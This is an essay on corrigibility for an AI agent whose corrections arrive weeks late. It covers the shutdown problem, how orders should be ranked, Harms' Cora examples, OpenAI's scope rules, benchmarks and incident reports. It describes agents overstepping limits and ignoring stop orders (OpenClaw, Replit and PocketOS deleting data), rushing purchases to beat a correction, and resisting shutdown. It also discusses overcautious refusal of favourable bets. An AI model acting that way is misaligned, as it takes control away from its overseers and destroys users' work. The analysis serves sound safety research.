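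The clinic agent has reason to be cautious about informal signs. If a trustee gives their less usual answer to a close question 15% of the time at random, two separate answers will differ about 26% of the time, even if their view hasn't changed. One casual remark in favor of solar is therefore weak evidence of a change of mind. A formal vote is much better evidence, partly because members have to discuss the question and settle on an answer.

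### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, so designers should govern this influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They criticize ParetoUD for making inaction too easy a choice, and propose five constraints on a system that tries to improve someone's well-being:

- It should not create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
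- The person should endorse the result when they look back on it.
- It should not shift their preferences too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.
- It should not make factual errors in the beliefs behind their preferences any worse.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

No constraint is enough by itself. Bob would look back happily on his conversion, so checking only for later approval would not rule it out. The limits on changing his preferences and adding to his false beliefs would have to do that. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the limits or the baseline, and they admit that using no intervention as the baseline works badly when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

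The constraint on factual errors is the easiest for the clinic agent to apply to its own reports, because the agent knows what it included and left out, even if it can't measure how a report changed the board's wishes. For example, if it mentions the solar supplier's delays, it should mention the diesel supplier's delays too.

### Could a distant agent spot a bad change?

A charity's board might switch to solar because it studied the costs, or because its members debated the charity's aims and came to care more about emissions. Both changes are legitimate. The board might also switch because a salesman lied to it, or because a solar company got its own employees elected and hid the connection. The last case is capture, in which outsiders take control of an organization for their own ends. The board could send the agent the same message in all four cases, so the agent can't tell from the message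 alone whether the change is legitimate.

Whether a changed instruction should count depends on how the change came about. For a person, one can ask whether they understood the facts, whether illness impaired their judgement and whether anyone deceived or threatened them. For a charity, one can also ask whether the board followed its own rules and whether members declared their interests. It also helps to ask whether those who changed their minds would still stand by the decision if they knew everything that led to it, since a board might not if it learned that a salesman had lied to it.

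Few of these facts reach the depot. The agent can verify a signature and, if it receives the minutes, check that enough members attended. It can't see pressure in a private meeting or an interest that nobody declared. Even fairly good detection would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that capture causes 2% of policy reversals, and that the agent flags 80% of those but also 10% of the legitimate ones. Only about 14% of the flagged reversals would involve capture, so an agent that refused all flagged orders would usually be defying a legitimate board.

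A suspicion can still justify a further check. The agent could ask a second authorized person to confirm the order and explain why it doubts the order. How much it should do in the meantime depends on what the order requires. Obeying a doubtful order to delay a purchase by a week usually does little harm, while sending the whole budget to an unfamiliar bank account may be impossible to undo.

The charity can also describe the warning signs in advance, as psychiatric directives do. It could require a second signature for any order that moves more than half the budget to a new supplier, so that the agent can apply a rule instead of judging the board's motives. The second signature should come from someone outside the board, perhaps a representative of the clinics, because a captured board could otherwise provide both signatures.

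## Corrigibility when corrections arrive late

If the board's order to switch to solar is genuine and properly signed but takes 20 days to reach the depot, the clinic agent will keep buying diesel generators that the charity no longer wants until the order arrives. The agent has done nothing disloyal, but nobody could have stopped it during those 20 days. Research on corrigible AI mostly assumes that a person can step in at once, so its conclusions may not hold for an agent like this.

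### A button that takes 20 days to press

Soares and colleagues set out the shutdown problem in 2015. The philosopher Thornley describes it as the problem of designing an agent that meets three conditions:

1. It shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button.
2. It does not try to stop people from pressing the button, or to make them press it.
3. It otherwise pursues its goals competently.

These conditions are hard to satisfy together. If finishing a task is worth 100 to the agent and shutdown is worth 0, the agent has a reason to disable its shutdown button. If its designers add a bonus of 120 for shutting down on request, it has a reason to provoke someone into pressing the button. They can instead make the bonus equal to the value of carrying on, an approach called utility indifference. But an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button has no reason to repair the button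 if it breaks.

In the simplest version of the problem, the agent acts, the person decides whether to press the button, and the agent responds immediately. With a lag, the agent can keep working between the press and the response. The clinic agent could defeat the button without tampering with it, by signing every contract before the signal arrived. For a distant agent, the second condition therefore has to rule out rushing to finish before a correction arrives, as well as tampering with the button.

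Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose an AI whose overriding aim is to keep designated people able to guide, correct and control it. Harms leaves open why a new command outranks an old one, and whether a command that the agent expects but has not yet received counts at all.

### Why the newest order wins

Suppose someone tells an agent on Monday to buy apples every week, and on Tuesday to buy oranges instead. The agent should obviously buy oranges, but explaining why is hard.

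An agent that followed the simplest rule, serving only the principal as they are now, would do nothing, because every order was given in the past. A spoken order is a fraction of a second old when the agent hears it, and the clinic agent's orders are at least 20 days old.

People presumably still want whatever they have not withdrawn, but an agent that has to estimate whether they do is again relying on its own model of them, which can lead to the problem of fully updated deference. The agent can avoid this estimate by following a fixed rule that each order stands until a newer one replaces it. Similarly, in American agency law, a revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. The fixed rule explains why Monday's order stands until Tuesday's arrives, but it assumes that Tuesday's order should replace it.

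Better information does not fully explain why a person's later instruction should override their earlier one. People usually know more on Tuesday than they did on Monday, but they also forget things, and someone who knows less than before can still give orders. An agent that ranked orders by information could also refuse today's order in favor of the one it expected tomorrow, when the person will know even more.

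Another difference is that people can know about their past orders but not their future ones. They can also answer questions now, whereas a note left on Monday covers only the questions its author thought of. This last reason is much weaker at the depot, because head office takes 40 days to answer a question even about its latest letter.

Lawyers resolve conflicts of this kind with the rule *lex posterior derogat priori*, under which a later law repeals an earlier law that is inconsistent with it. Age alone does not weaken a law, so an old law against murder is as binding as a new one. One justification for the rule is that the legislature presumably knew about the earlier law and meant to replace it. Another is that the current legislature's views should prevail over those of its predecessors. The philosopher Peter Suber objects that the power of laws to change other laws doesn't explain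 why only newer laws can repeal older ones by implication.

The presumption that whoever issues a new order knew about the earlier one is also weaker for the charity than for a legislature. A new director might order solar panels without having seen the diesel order. The solar order still replaces the diesel order, but the director may have lacked facts that the agent has already reported. If the charity sent the solar order on day 30 and the agent's report arrived on day 35, the agent should point out that the order was sent before the report arrived.

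None of these arguments fully explains why the newest order should take precedence immediately. A weaker requirement, that the newer of two conflicting orders must eventually take precedence, is easier to defend because a principal must remain able to correct the agent.

### Five ways to rank orders

An agent could combine old and new orders in several ways, and some leave its principal with more control than others.

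| Policy | How the agent ranks orders | What it buys after Tuesday's order | Can the person correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Each order outranks all earlier ones | Oranges | Yes |
| Past-favoring | Orders from a chosen time in the past come first | It depends on the chosen time | Yes, if that time is not too remote |
| Delayed | The newest order wins, but only after a wait | Apples at first, then oranges | Yes, if the wait is not too long |
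| Time-neutral | All orders count equally | Neither clearly wins | Only by repeating the new order |
| Reverse | Each order outranks all later ones | Apples | No |

Whether the past-favoring agent can be corrected depends on whether the time it favors moves forward. If it always gives priority to the previous day's orders, it will switch to oranges on Wednesday. If it always favors orders from the day it was first instructed, nobody can redirect it.

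The time-neutral agent treats orders like votes. Suppose it asks a person every day for a year which fruit to buy. The person says apples for 364 days, then oranges on the last day because apples have become very expensive. The count is now 364 to 1, so the person would have to ask for oranges another 364 times to change the result. Careful supervision would make a charity lose control of such an agent, because each check-in that confirmed diesel would add another vote for diesel.

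The standard policy is the most natural of the five, but it needs care when several people speak for the principal. Suppose four trustees write to the agent in favor of diesel and a fifth then writes in favor of solar. If the agent treats each message as a separate order, it will follow whichever arrives last and buy solar. It should instead count the five messages as votes in one decision. Since an unreliable link could deliver them weeks apart, the charity would do better to count the votes itself and send only the result. The agent should also rank orders by when the charity sent them, because an older letter may arrive after a newer one.

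Because newer orders must eventually win, a self-binding clause may delay correction but not prevent it. A clause to ignore panicked orders in the first week of a blockade delays correction by at most a week, whereas a clause to ignore every future order for solar would prevent it permanently.

### How long is too long?

How long a correction can safely be delayed depends on how much the agent can do in the meantime that nobody can undo. A program that makes thousands of irreversible trades each second could do serious damage in one second, while a space probe that is only taking measurements can usually wait a day. The limit therefore cannot be a fixed number of days. It is unclear where the limit lies between a millisecond, which makes no practical difference, and a billion years, which leaves nobody in control.

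Suppose the budget for the clinics is $900,000, the agent spends $10,000 a day for 90 days, and it can't return or sell unwanted generators. If the board changes its mind, the agent will waste $200,000 before the news arrives.

Some mistakes take longer to correct because the charity learns of them only from the agent's reports. A report takes 20 days to arrive, the board might need five days to decide, and the correction takes another 20. During those 45 days, the agent spends $450,000, or half the budget. With a lag of 90 days, it would finish the job before any correction arrived.

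The charity could therefore limit its possible loss directly. If it is willing to lose $50,000 after changing its mind, the agent can make irreversible commitments of at most

$50,000 / 20 = $2,500 a day

For mistakes that take 45 days to correct, the limit would be about $1,100 a day. But even at $2,500 a day, the agent would spend only $225,000 in 90 days, and most of the clinics would not get their generators in time.

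A right to cancel would do more good. If suppliers let the agent cancel any order free of charge for 20 days, it could keep spending at the full rate. When news of the board's change of mind arrived, the agent could still cancel every order it had placed since the vote, so nothing would be wasted.

An agent needs a good reason to add its own delay to the lag. For example, the charity might ask it to wait two days before starting any large new purchase, so that head office can withdraw a hasty order. The agent should usually exempt orders to stop, since there is less reason to protect the charity from those and more work may become impossible to undo during the wait.

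### Cora and the ordinary laundry

Harms uses stories about Cora, a household AI, and her principal, Prince, to show what corrigible behavior might look like. In one, Prince tells her to do the laundry. Cora realizes she could pay a cheap laundry service and earn more than its fee in the time she saved. Prince isn't available to discuss this, so she does the laundry in the ordinary way. Complicated plans are more likely to have consequences Prince didn't foresee, and she can suggest the idea later.

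In another story, Prince sends Cora to buy bread, and she overhears at the store that he is gluten-intolerant. She can't check with him, so she buys ordinary bread as ordered. Harms lists this rigidity among the downsides of corrigibility. The mistake is tolerable because the store accepts returns. Under American law, a human agent could probably read "bread" as bread that Prince can eat. Cora's approach gives up some usefulness to make her easier to predict.

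She sometimes acts without orders if the result is easy to undo. When she finds a candle burning in an empty room, she blows it out, because Prince can relight it but can't recover burned wax. She then tells him, in case he had a reason for lighting it. She also checks whether an old order still applies. After drawing cats for hours at Prince's request, she realizes he may have wanted only a few pictures and asks whether to continue.

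Cora puts contacting Prince ahead of her errands when something unexpected happens. On the way to buy bread, she meets a journalist who asks her about Prince and politics. She gives bland answers, reluctantly agrees to return the next day, and hurries home to tell Prince before buying the bread.

If Prince died or disappeared without explanation for a long time, Cora would write a note explaining that she no longer had a principal, finish any order she was carrying out, and go into a coma. If he had named a successor, she would be corrigible to that person instead.

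This plan suits hour-long errands better than a 90-day purchase. If the charity dissolved on day two, an agent that finished its current order could still spend nearly the whole $900,000. Under American agency law, the agent's authority would probably have ended already. A safer version of Cora's rule would let the agent finish only those steps that would cause harm if left incomplete, such as unloading a truck that had arrived.

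The clinic agent also needs to know how long the charity must be silent before the agent treats it as gone. With a 20-day lag and an unreliable link, a month of silence may be normal. The charity should set the time limit, because an agent that set its own could go dormant after one lost message or keep buying for a charity that no longer existed.

### Declining a good bet

Cora's caution can lead her to turn down bets that look favorable. Harms considers an action with a 60% chance of a result that the principal values at +100 and a 40% chance of an irreversible mistake worth −100. The agent can't ask, and the opportunity won't come again. The expected value is

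0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20

An agent that maximized its principal's expected satisfaction would take the action. Harms thinks a corrigible agent would do nothing unless the principal had already ordered the action and confirmed that they understood the risk. It might not even calculate the expected value, because the action is outside the work it has permission to do.

Cora faces a similar choice when Prince gives her an automated test of her hacking ability. The computer she is supposed to break into doesn't respond, but she could get in through another machine that Prince never mentioned. She thinks harm is unlikely and that there is an 80% chance he intended her to use that machine. Since she can't contact him, she submits a report about her uncertainty instead.

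One reason for such caution is that the probabilities are the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong. In the first example, the bet is worth nothing on average if the true chance of success is 50%, and does more harm than good if it is lower. Overestimating the chance by ten percentage points is therefore enough to remove the whole benefit. If the bet fails, the principal also has a loss they cannot reverse, whereas declining would have left them where they were.

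But always declining can be wasteful when many small, similar bets come up, even if it makes sense for one large gamble. An agent that turned down 100 independent bets of this kind would give up 2,000 on average. If the probabilities were right, accepting all of them would produce an overall loss less than 2% of the time.

The charity can avoid much of this waste by authorizing small risks in advance. It might let the agent try an unfamiliar supplier whenever the possible loss is below $1,000, up to a total of $10,000. The agent would then be acting on instructions when it took the risk, and the charity would have decided how much it was willing to lose.

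### Orders that have not come yet

Suppose the agent at the depot is 95% sure that an order to buy solar will arrive on day 60. It can't tell whether the board has already voted for solar and the order just hasn't reached it, or the board hasn't met yet and could still decide against solar.

An order that the agent expects should not outrank one it has received. Otherwise, the agent could refuse any instruction by predicting that its principal would later withdraw it. If the principal objected, the agent could predict that they would withdraw the objection too, so they would have no reliable way to correct the agent.

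An expected order can still affect how the agent carries out its current one. If the agent foresees an order to stop buying, it should not rush to finish buying before the order arrives. If it raised its spending from $10,000 to $40,000 a day during the ten days before it expected the order, it would put $400,000 beyond the charity's reach instead of $100,000. This would defeat the correction just as disconnecting the modem would. When the mandate leaves the sequence of purchases open, the agent can also leave the hardest ones to reverse until last.

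Acting on forecasts also makes them look more accurate than they are. If the agent buys solar panels early, the board may approve them because they have already arrived. The agent will then record a correct prediction, even if the board would otherwise have chosen diesel.

Goldstein's design in *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI* counts an AI's later goals as well as its present ones, so it would give the expected order direct weight. An agent that expected the charity to give it the goal of buying solar would partly favor solar before the order arrived, so it could start following a correction that nobody had made.

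### Putting time into the mathematics

Harms has tried to define corrigibility with a formula based on the measure of power in the queen example. To allow for people who change, he treats the principal as a series of moments, each with its own values and actions. The AI's score is an average over T moments:

(1/T) Σₜ empowermentₜ × similarityₜ

Empowerment is how much power the AI gives the principal at moment t, compared with doing nothing. Similarity is how close the principal's values are to what they would have been if the AI had done nothing.

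Giving every moment equal weight makes old commands permanent. If the principal once ordered the AI to turn everything into paperclips, the AI would always have some reason to do so, even after the principal changed their mind, because the original moment would still be part of the average. Harms notes that this could occasionally be useful, for example if someone gave a good order and later tried to cancel it because of a brain tumor.

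Equal weight also gives the AI a reason to ignore an order to shut down. Obeying on day 30 would deprive the principal of a useful agent on all the remaining days. For the same reason, the AI might refuse to spend money. The measure treats future principals as if they could want almost anything, so evidence about what they will probably want makes no difference. Even with a well-founded forecast that the board will choose solar, the possibility of other orders could stop the AI from buying anything.

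Harms therefore suggests giving much more weight to the present. The AI would estimate the current time from clocks and its memory, and mainly serve the principal as they are at that moment. Old orders would then have little influence on the AI, and it would have less reason to save everything for the future.

A long lag creates a new problem for this version. The charity's decisions take 20 days to reach the clinic agent. To give today's charity as much power as possible, the agent should save the whole budget for the letter that head office might be writing now. Tomorrow, it would have the same reason to save the budget for tomorrow's letter. Any letter that arrived would come from the charity as it was 20 days earlier.

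Harms also suggests spreading the weight over a period instead of putting it all on one moment. For the clinic agent, this period would have to reach back more than 20 days, or no order would count by the time it arrived.

One reader raised a different objection, that an AI that cares only about today's principal may want to rewrite itself to serve that version of the principal forever. If it did this on November 6, its later versions would still be loyal to the principal as they were that day, whatever the principal wanted afterward.

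Harms replied that this doesn't sound like a corrigible agent. Such an agent would tell its principal that its loyalty was about to pass to their later self, and ask whether they saw this as a flaw. He thought the formula would make the AI freeze its loyalties only if the principal's order indicated that they wanted this. People who ask for paperclips usually want to be able to ask for something else next week. But if the AI thought that almost nobody would ask for paperclips unless they valued nothing else, the problem would remain.

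The reader accepted much of this reply but asked about a harder case, in which an AI starts a task and must leave its principal free to stop it halfway. While working on a simplified problem at the reader's request, Harms found a more serious flaw, which he described in November 2025.

In a simplified version, let f(a, b) be the result that the AI produces when someone's real values are a and their order expresses values b. Let v and v′ be two sets of values drawn at random. The measure of power is then the average of

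v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))

The measure's first term covers cases where an order differs from the person's real values, and its second term, which is subtracted, covers cases where they match. An AI can therefore score well by obeying orders that don't match people's real values and producing terrible results when orders do match. Real people's orders usually match their values, so they would usually get the terrible results.

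Removing the second term takes away this incentive but may create another. If an order were ambiguous, the AI might accumulate power until its principal clarified it, and a long lag would give it plenty of time to do so.

Harms also became less hopeful about correcting an imperfect AI step by step. A small improvement in corrigibility might require a very different mind, and developers might run out of visible faults to fix long before the AI was safe. If they had to correct the AI remotely, as with the clinic agent, each round of reports and corrections would take at least 40 days. Harms still thinks corrigibility is a more promising target than the whole of human values.

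### Who keeps the line open

Carey and Tom Everitt define a related property called shutdown instructability. Roughly, it requires that the human ask the AI to shut down whenever continuing would be harmful, that the AI obey, and that shutting down be safe. An AI that meets these conditions protects people from harm, but only if someone knows about the danger and gets a message through in time. The charity knows only what the clinic agent was doing 20 days ago. Shutting down may also be unsafe if it leaves a clinic without power.

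Other proposals try to remove the AI's reasons for resisting. One changes the AI's goal so that accepting an update earns as much as the AI predicts it could have earned by blocking the update without any loss. The AI then gains nothing by doing so. Another would train agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent ignores how likely it is to be shut down on any particular date, so hearing that a stop order is probably on its way would give it no reason to hurry.

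These approaches could make the clinic agent willing to accept a correction that arrives, but they don't obviously give it a reason to replace a broken modem so that corrections can reach it. *Corrigibility*, a reference page, describes a stronger form in which an AI would rebuild its shutdown button if something destroyed it. The page leaves this out of the basic definition because people might prefer an AI to be passive about its own shutdown. That is reasonable in a laboratory where staff can repair the button, but at the depot a flat battery could prevent anyone from correcting a passive agent.

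Nayebi ranks access to the off switch above success at the task, so an agent built that way would have a reason to repair its link before buying more generators. But if the agent applied this ranking too literally, it might keep improving the link indefinitely, putting even a third backup modem ahead of a clinic's power supply. Harms warns of a similar excess with an example in which Cora follows Prince around so that he can correct her, and leaves him alone only after he explains that he will correct her better if he rests.

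An agent can estimate the value of repairing its link to its principal. Suppose the clinic agent's modem fails on day 30, when the charity still wants diesel. The agent continues to spend $10,000 a day, and the charity changes its mind once every 100 days on average. If the link stays down until day 90, the agent will spend an average of about $149,000 on generators after the charity has stopped wanting them. If the agent restores the link immediately, the average falls to about $78,000, even with the 20-day lag. The repair is therefore worth about $70,000, so the agent should spend $3,000 on a new modem if its mandate allows this.

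The charity should say in advance how good the link needs to be and how much the agent may spend on it. One working connection and one tested spare might be enough. If a connection fails, the agent should report it, repair it within the agreed limit, and return to its work.

If the agent cannot restore the link, it should not keep making irreversible purchases at the normal rate. The charity accepted that rate when it expected it could object within a known time. If the charity was willing to lose at most $50,000 on unwanted generators, the agent should commit no more than that in total until it hears from someone with authority to let it continue, unless the charity has given it different instructions for a clinic in urgent need.

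## What AI agents now do when instructions change

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, sets limits of this kind. It requires a model that acts for a user to work within an agreed "scope of autonomy". OpenAI added this requirement in September 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* list several later revisions of the document, most recently in August 2026, but no change to the requirement.

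### A time limit on every task

The scope covers which parts of a job the model may pursue, how much money, time or data it may use, and when it must stop and ask. In OpenAI's example, someone asks an assistant to book a business trip to London through a saved travel account. Before booking anything, the assistant lists what it plans to do for the user, including a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline for all the reservations.

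Every scope must also include a shutdown timer. Without further contact, the model keeps working until the timer runs out, then stops until someone confirms a new scope. Voyager's software instead starts a backup mission if nobody gets through. Stopping is the safer default for an agent that spends its principal's money, but it can leave work half finished. OpenAI tells models to prepare for this by, for example, backing up data before an irreversible step and recording how to undo what they have done.

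A short timer would be awkward at the depot. If the clinic agent had a 30-day scope and asked for a new one only when it expired, the agent would sit idle for the 40 days it takes to get a reply. To avoid a gap, it would have to ask ten days before the first scope began. The charity would therefore need to send renewals without waiting for a request.

Under OpenAI's rules for changed circumstances, a model that can't finish the job within its scope, or could do much better with a wider one, should tell the user and seek approval. It must not widen the scope itself, even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. The clinic agent could therefore recommend solar panels but not buy them. American agency law would put roughly the same limit on a human employee.

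OpenAI also wants models to ask before any costly action if an instruction seems to conflict with what they otherwise believe the user intends. This could cover an order for diesel that the agent suspects the board no longer wants. In ordinary conversation, however, when it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards assuming the earlier context still applies, taking into account how much time has passed between messages.

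These rules work well if somebody answers. They don't cover what the model should do when it has asked a question, the timer has weeks left and no reply comes. OpenAI's general advice for unclear goals is to minimize the expected harm from irreversible mistakes, which would probably lead the clinic agent to hold off on large orders. But holding off could also do irreversible harm, if the clinic loses its vaccines because no generator came.

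OpenAI adds that its released models do not yet fully follow the document, so the rules describe the company's intentions more accurately than its models' behavior.

### Tests with users who change their minds

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Task-oriented Agent*, tested how well models keep track of a request over simulated days or weeks. A simulated user wants a car, a house or tickets, but nothing on offer is suitable. The model sets a reminder and the user goes quiet. Later, a monitoring program sends the model new listings. The model should contact the user if something fits and stay silent otherwise, and half the cases call for silence.

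In the harder cases, the user responds to the model's first useful alert by changing the requirements. The model then has to replace its old reminder with a new one and wait again. Most models did much worse on these cases.

| Model | Simple cases completed | Cases with a change of mind completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 46% |
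| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B after extra training | 94% | 85% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash often closed the task or stopped responding just after the user had asked for something new. Gemini 3 Pro scored low mostly because it kept failing to reply in the required format. Format probably also explains part of Qwen's gain from extra training, because its 1,052 training conversations used the same format as the test. There were only 54 of the harder cases, so the gap between 85% and 72% is a difference of seven conversations. All of these models are older than the best ones available in late 2026.

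In Shi and colleagues' test, users tell the agent that they have changed their minds. Users in other tests do too, but the tests differ in when the change comes. According to Zhang and colleagues, InterruptBench introduces the change on a schedule, AgentChangeBench moves to a new goal once the agent has met the current one, and EHR-ChatQA revises the goal after the agent fails.

In Zhang and colleagues' own test, Drift-Bench++, the agent shops on a simulated website or handles requests for a simulated retailer or airline. The user may start to want something different when their patience runs low or when one of the agent's questions makes them reconsider. They don't announce the change in full, so the agent has to find out by asking. Each question uses up some patience, and a wrong proposal uses up more.

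The researchers ran several methods with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One never asked questions and another simply asked them. A third, Memory Ledger, tracked what the user wanted as the conversation went on. They also added a verification step to the ledger, and built an agent that carried lessons from one task to the next. The table gives the share of tasks each method completed correctly after the user's wishes had changed.

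| Method | Shopping website | Retailer | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 46% | 33% | 29% |
| Plain questions | 49% | 56% | 41% |
| Memory Ledger | 52% | 59% | 41% |
| Ledger with verification | 53% | 62% | 39% |
| Lessons from earlier tasks | 53% | 61% | 37% |

Asking the user questions at all made the biggest difference, especially at the retailer, where the agent changes orders and accounts instead of just searching. Keeping a running record of the user's wishes added two or three points on the website and at the retailer. It added nothing at the airline, where results varied so much between runs that the differences among the questioning methods mean little.

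The researchers also counted failures in which the agent did what the user had previously wanted. On the shopping website, this happened in 9.7% of tasks for the agent that never asked questions and 6.8% for the agent with the ledger. A method called Belief Graph reduced this to 4.4% but completed fewer tasks overall than the agent that never asked, since an agent that avoids acting on outdated instructions can still buy the wrong item.

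Misunderstandings are common outside the laboratory too. Zhang and colleagues examined 16,596 conversations from a working agent service over ten weeks. Of the conversations on which two AI judges strictly agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user asked for and what they wanted. These conversations took more steps and received lower ratings. The figure covers every kind of mismatch, including requests that were vague from the start, so it doesn't show how often people changed their minds.

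None of these tests, including Drift-Bench++, gives an agent an old instruction, a principal it can't reach and a few clues that the principal may have changed.

Such a test would not be hard to build. An agent could receive a dated order and then, depending on the run, find nothing new, a doubled fuel price, an ambiguous remark in meeting minutes, or a press release announcing a switch to solar. In half the runs, the principal would still want the original order. Without those runs, an agent could get a perfect score by abandoning every instruction after a week. Shi and colleagues' test has a similar safeguard, since some of its cases reward silence.

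### What goes wrong in use

Incident reports show how agents fail with real users. For *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started with 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents. They found 950 candidates by searching for the names of 98 agent products, for a tag the databases use, and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. They checked each candidate against the original news reports and kept the 695 that involved a real agent, an actual failure and a person who used or encountered the agent.

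Two researchers sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could count under several. They separately coded the same fifth of the incidents and mostly agreed. In a sample of 280 records that the search had passed over, the researchers found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests that the search missed roughly 230 in all.

One of the 12 categories covers agents whose behavior drifts from their intended role or from what the user currently wants. It has 56 cases, but this is not a count of stale instructions, because most of the cases the researchers describe involve a change in the agent. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, picked up racist language from its users within 16 hours. In another case, customers of an office vending business persuaded the Claude agent running it to cut prices and give away stock until the business went broke.

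The category for authority extended beyond its original purpose is closer to the problem. In 28 of its 44 cases, the agent was working largely on its own. One of the other 16 is an almost pure example of permission lasting after the principal has withdrawn consent. Microsoft's Copilot kept returning material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them, because it still had copies from when they were public.

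The databases contain only what people noticed and reported, so these counts don't measure how often agents fail. The databases probably undercount failures caused by outdated instructions more than most other failures. An agent that carries out an old instruction correctly appears to have succeeded, and a user who no longer wanted the result may blame themselves for not saying so.

### The inbox that would not stop

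One incident shows how an agent can lose an instruction that is still in force. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had been trying out OpenClaw, a program that turns a language model into a permanently running agent with tools and memory. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the agent worked well for weeks on a test inbox. In February 2026, Yue connected it to her real inbox, which was larger, and told it to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to".

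The agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue told it to stop several times from her phone, but it kept going, and she had to run to her computer to end the program. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports only that the agent tried to delete emails, whereas TechBriefly and the Carnegie Mellon researchers report that it deleted more than 200.

Yue said that the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, in which a program shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep working with it. A bigger inbox adds more text to the conversation, which may be why the problem had not appeared in the test. It is unclear from the published accounts why the stop commands also failed. The program may have been finishing a series of deletions before it processed new messages.

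Yue's wishes never changed, so her instruction was not stale. But the result was much the same, because the agent acted on a mandate that didn't match her wishes. Her failed attempt to stop it is more worrying for anyone relying on late corrections, since her messages arrived within a few seconds and still didn't work.

Forgetting instructions is a general problem on long jobs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI also notes that ChatGPT drops parts of very long conversations, and that users may not know which parts the model can still see.

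Better memory would help, but the restriction doesn't have to depend on it. If Yue's email account had let the agent archive messages but not delete them, the agent could have forgotten her instruction without destroying anything. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* makes this point about prohibitions in general. When a user types one into a conversation, the agent weighs it against everything else there, and other content may outweigh it. In July 2025, for example, a programming agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's live database during an explicit freeze on changes.

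### Permissions that run out

An expiry date limits how long an agent can act on a permission that nobody has thought about since granting it. In the Copilot case, if the copies had expired after a week, most of the private material would soon have been out of reach.

Permissions that expire don't prevent fast mistakes. A programming agent working for the company PocketOS deleted the live database and its backups in about nine seconds, using an access key issued for managing web domains. The key also allowed deletion, so a narrower permission would have prevented the damage, but a one-hour time limit would not have.

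The agent should not keep time itself, because a language model has no internal clock and has to infer the time from what it reads. In *AgentTime* (2026), a test with 222 tasks, models judged how long they had been working much less accurately without time cues. The typical error grew fivefold for OpenAI's Sol, 2.5-fold for its Astra and 1.9-fold for Anthropic's Fable. Most of the increase came from short questions that the models had to stretch to a requested length, so the effect may be smaller on ordinary long jobs.

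Automatic timers can fail too. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of OpenClaw agents, scheduled tasks often did not run when they should have. If a charity relies on a scheduled task to cancel its agent's permission, the permission stays in force whenever the task fails. It is safer to put the expiry date in the permission itself and have the bank or supplier check it at each purchase, so that a failure stops the purchase.

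Suppose the charity gives the clinic agent 30-day permissions and times each renewal to arrive just as the last permission ends. With a 20-day lag, it must send each renewal 20 days ahead. If the board decides to switch to solar just before sending a renewal, it can withhold the renewal, and the agent will have to stop in 20 days. If the board decides just after sending it, the agent can go on buying for another 50 days. At $10,000 a day, the charity would spend between $200,000 and $500,000 on generators it no longer wanted.

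A direct order to stop would take only 20 days, so letting permissions expire is mainly useful when that order gets lost or the charity forgets to send it. Ten-day permissions would cut the longest wait from 50 days to 30, but a 90-day job would then need eight renewals instead of two. If the link loses one message in 20, the chance of at least one needless stop rises from about 10% to 34%. The charity could reduce that risk by sending every renewal twice.

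Instructions should also carry the date the charity sent them. Adding a date takes almost no effort, but neither Shi and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues test whether it makes a model more careful with an old order, so a model might read the date and act as it would have without one.

### Commitments in stages

OpenAI tells models to prefer actions that they can easily undo. In its example, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails. The assistant offers to archive them instead, and to show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any. Following the same approach, the clinic agent would reserve generators first, confirm the order later and pay last.

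An agent may be unable to reverse a step, whatever it intended. Google's Antigravity agent, asked to clear one project's temporary files, wiped a whole section of the user's disk with a command that skips the recycle bin. Another agent, while exploring a booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't put them back when the user asked. The Carnegie Mellon researchers conclude that developers have to build reversibility into what they let an agent do, because they can't add it afterwards.

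This is another reason for the charity to arrange cancellation rights in advance. The agent should not treat a purchase as reversible just because it expects the supplier to be reasonable.

### A stop that reaches the work

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on interrupting AI agents, identifies the hardest cases as those in which a human oversees the agent only occasionally. In the incidents that the Carnegie Mellon researchers collected, people who regained control of an agent generally did so by a different means from the one they used to instruct it. Even Yue, who was watching her agent, had to end the program on her computer. In Germany, a man's smart speaker was blasting music at 2 a.m. and stopped only when police entered his apartment and unplugged it.

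Stopping an agent may not stop what it has started. At an Australian telecommunications company, a program kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to halt it, and halting it did not bring back those already on the road. OpenAI requires a model that passes work to other agents or to outsiders to make sure they respect stop requests too. A charity's suppliers would need to agree to this in their contracts.

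The charity can also stop the agent's spending without getting a message to the depot. If every payment goes through a bank near head office, the board can freeze the account within minutes of voting for solar. The agent's next payment will then fail, perhaps weeks before the letter arrives. The charity will still owe money on contracts the agent has already signed. Because the agent won't know from the failed payment why it failed, the mandate should state that a frozen account means "stop buying and wait". Otherwise, a persistent agent might treat the freeze as a technical fault and look for another way to pay.

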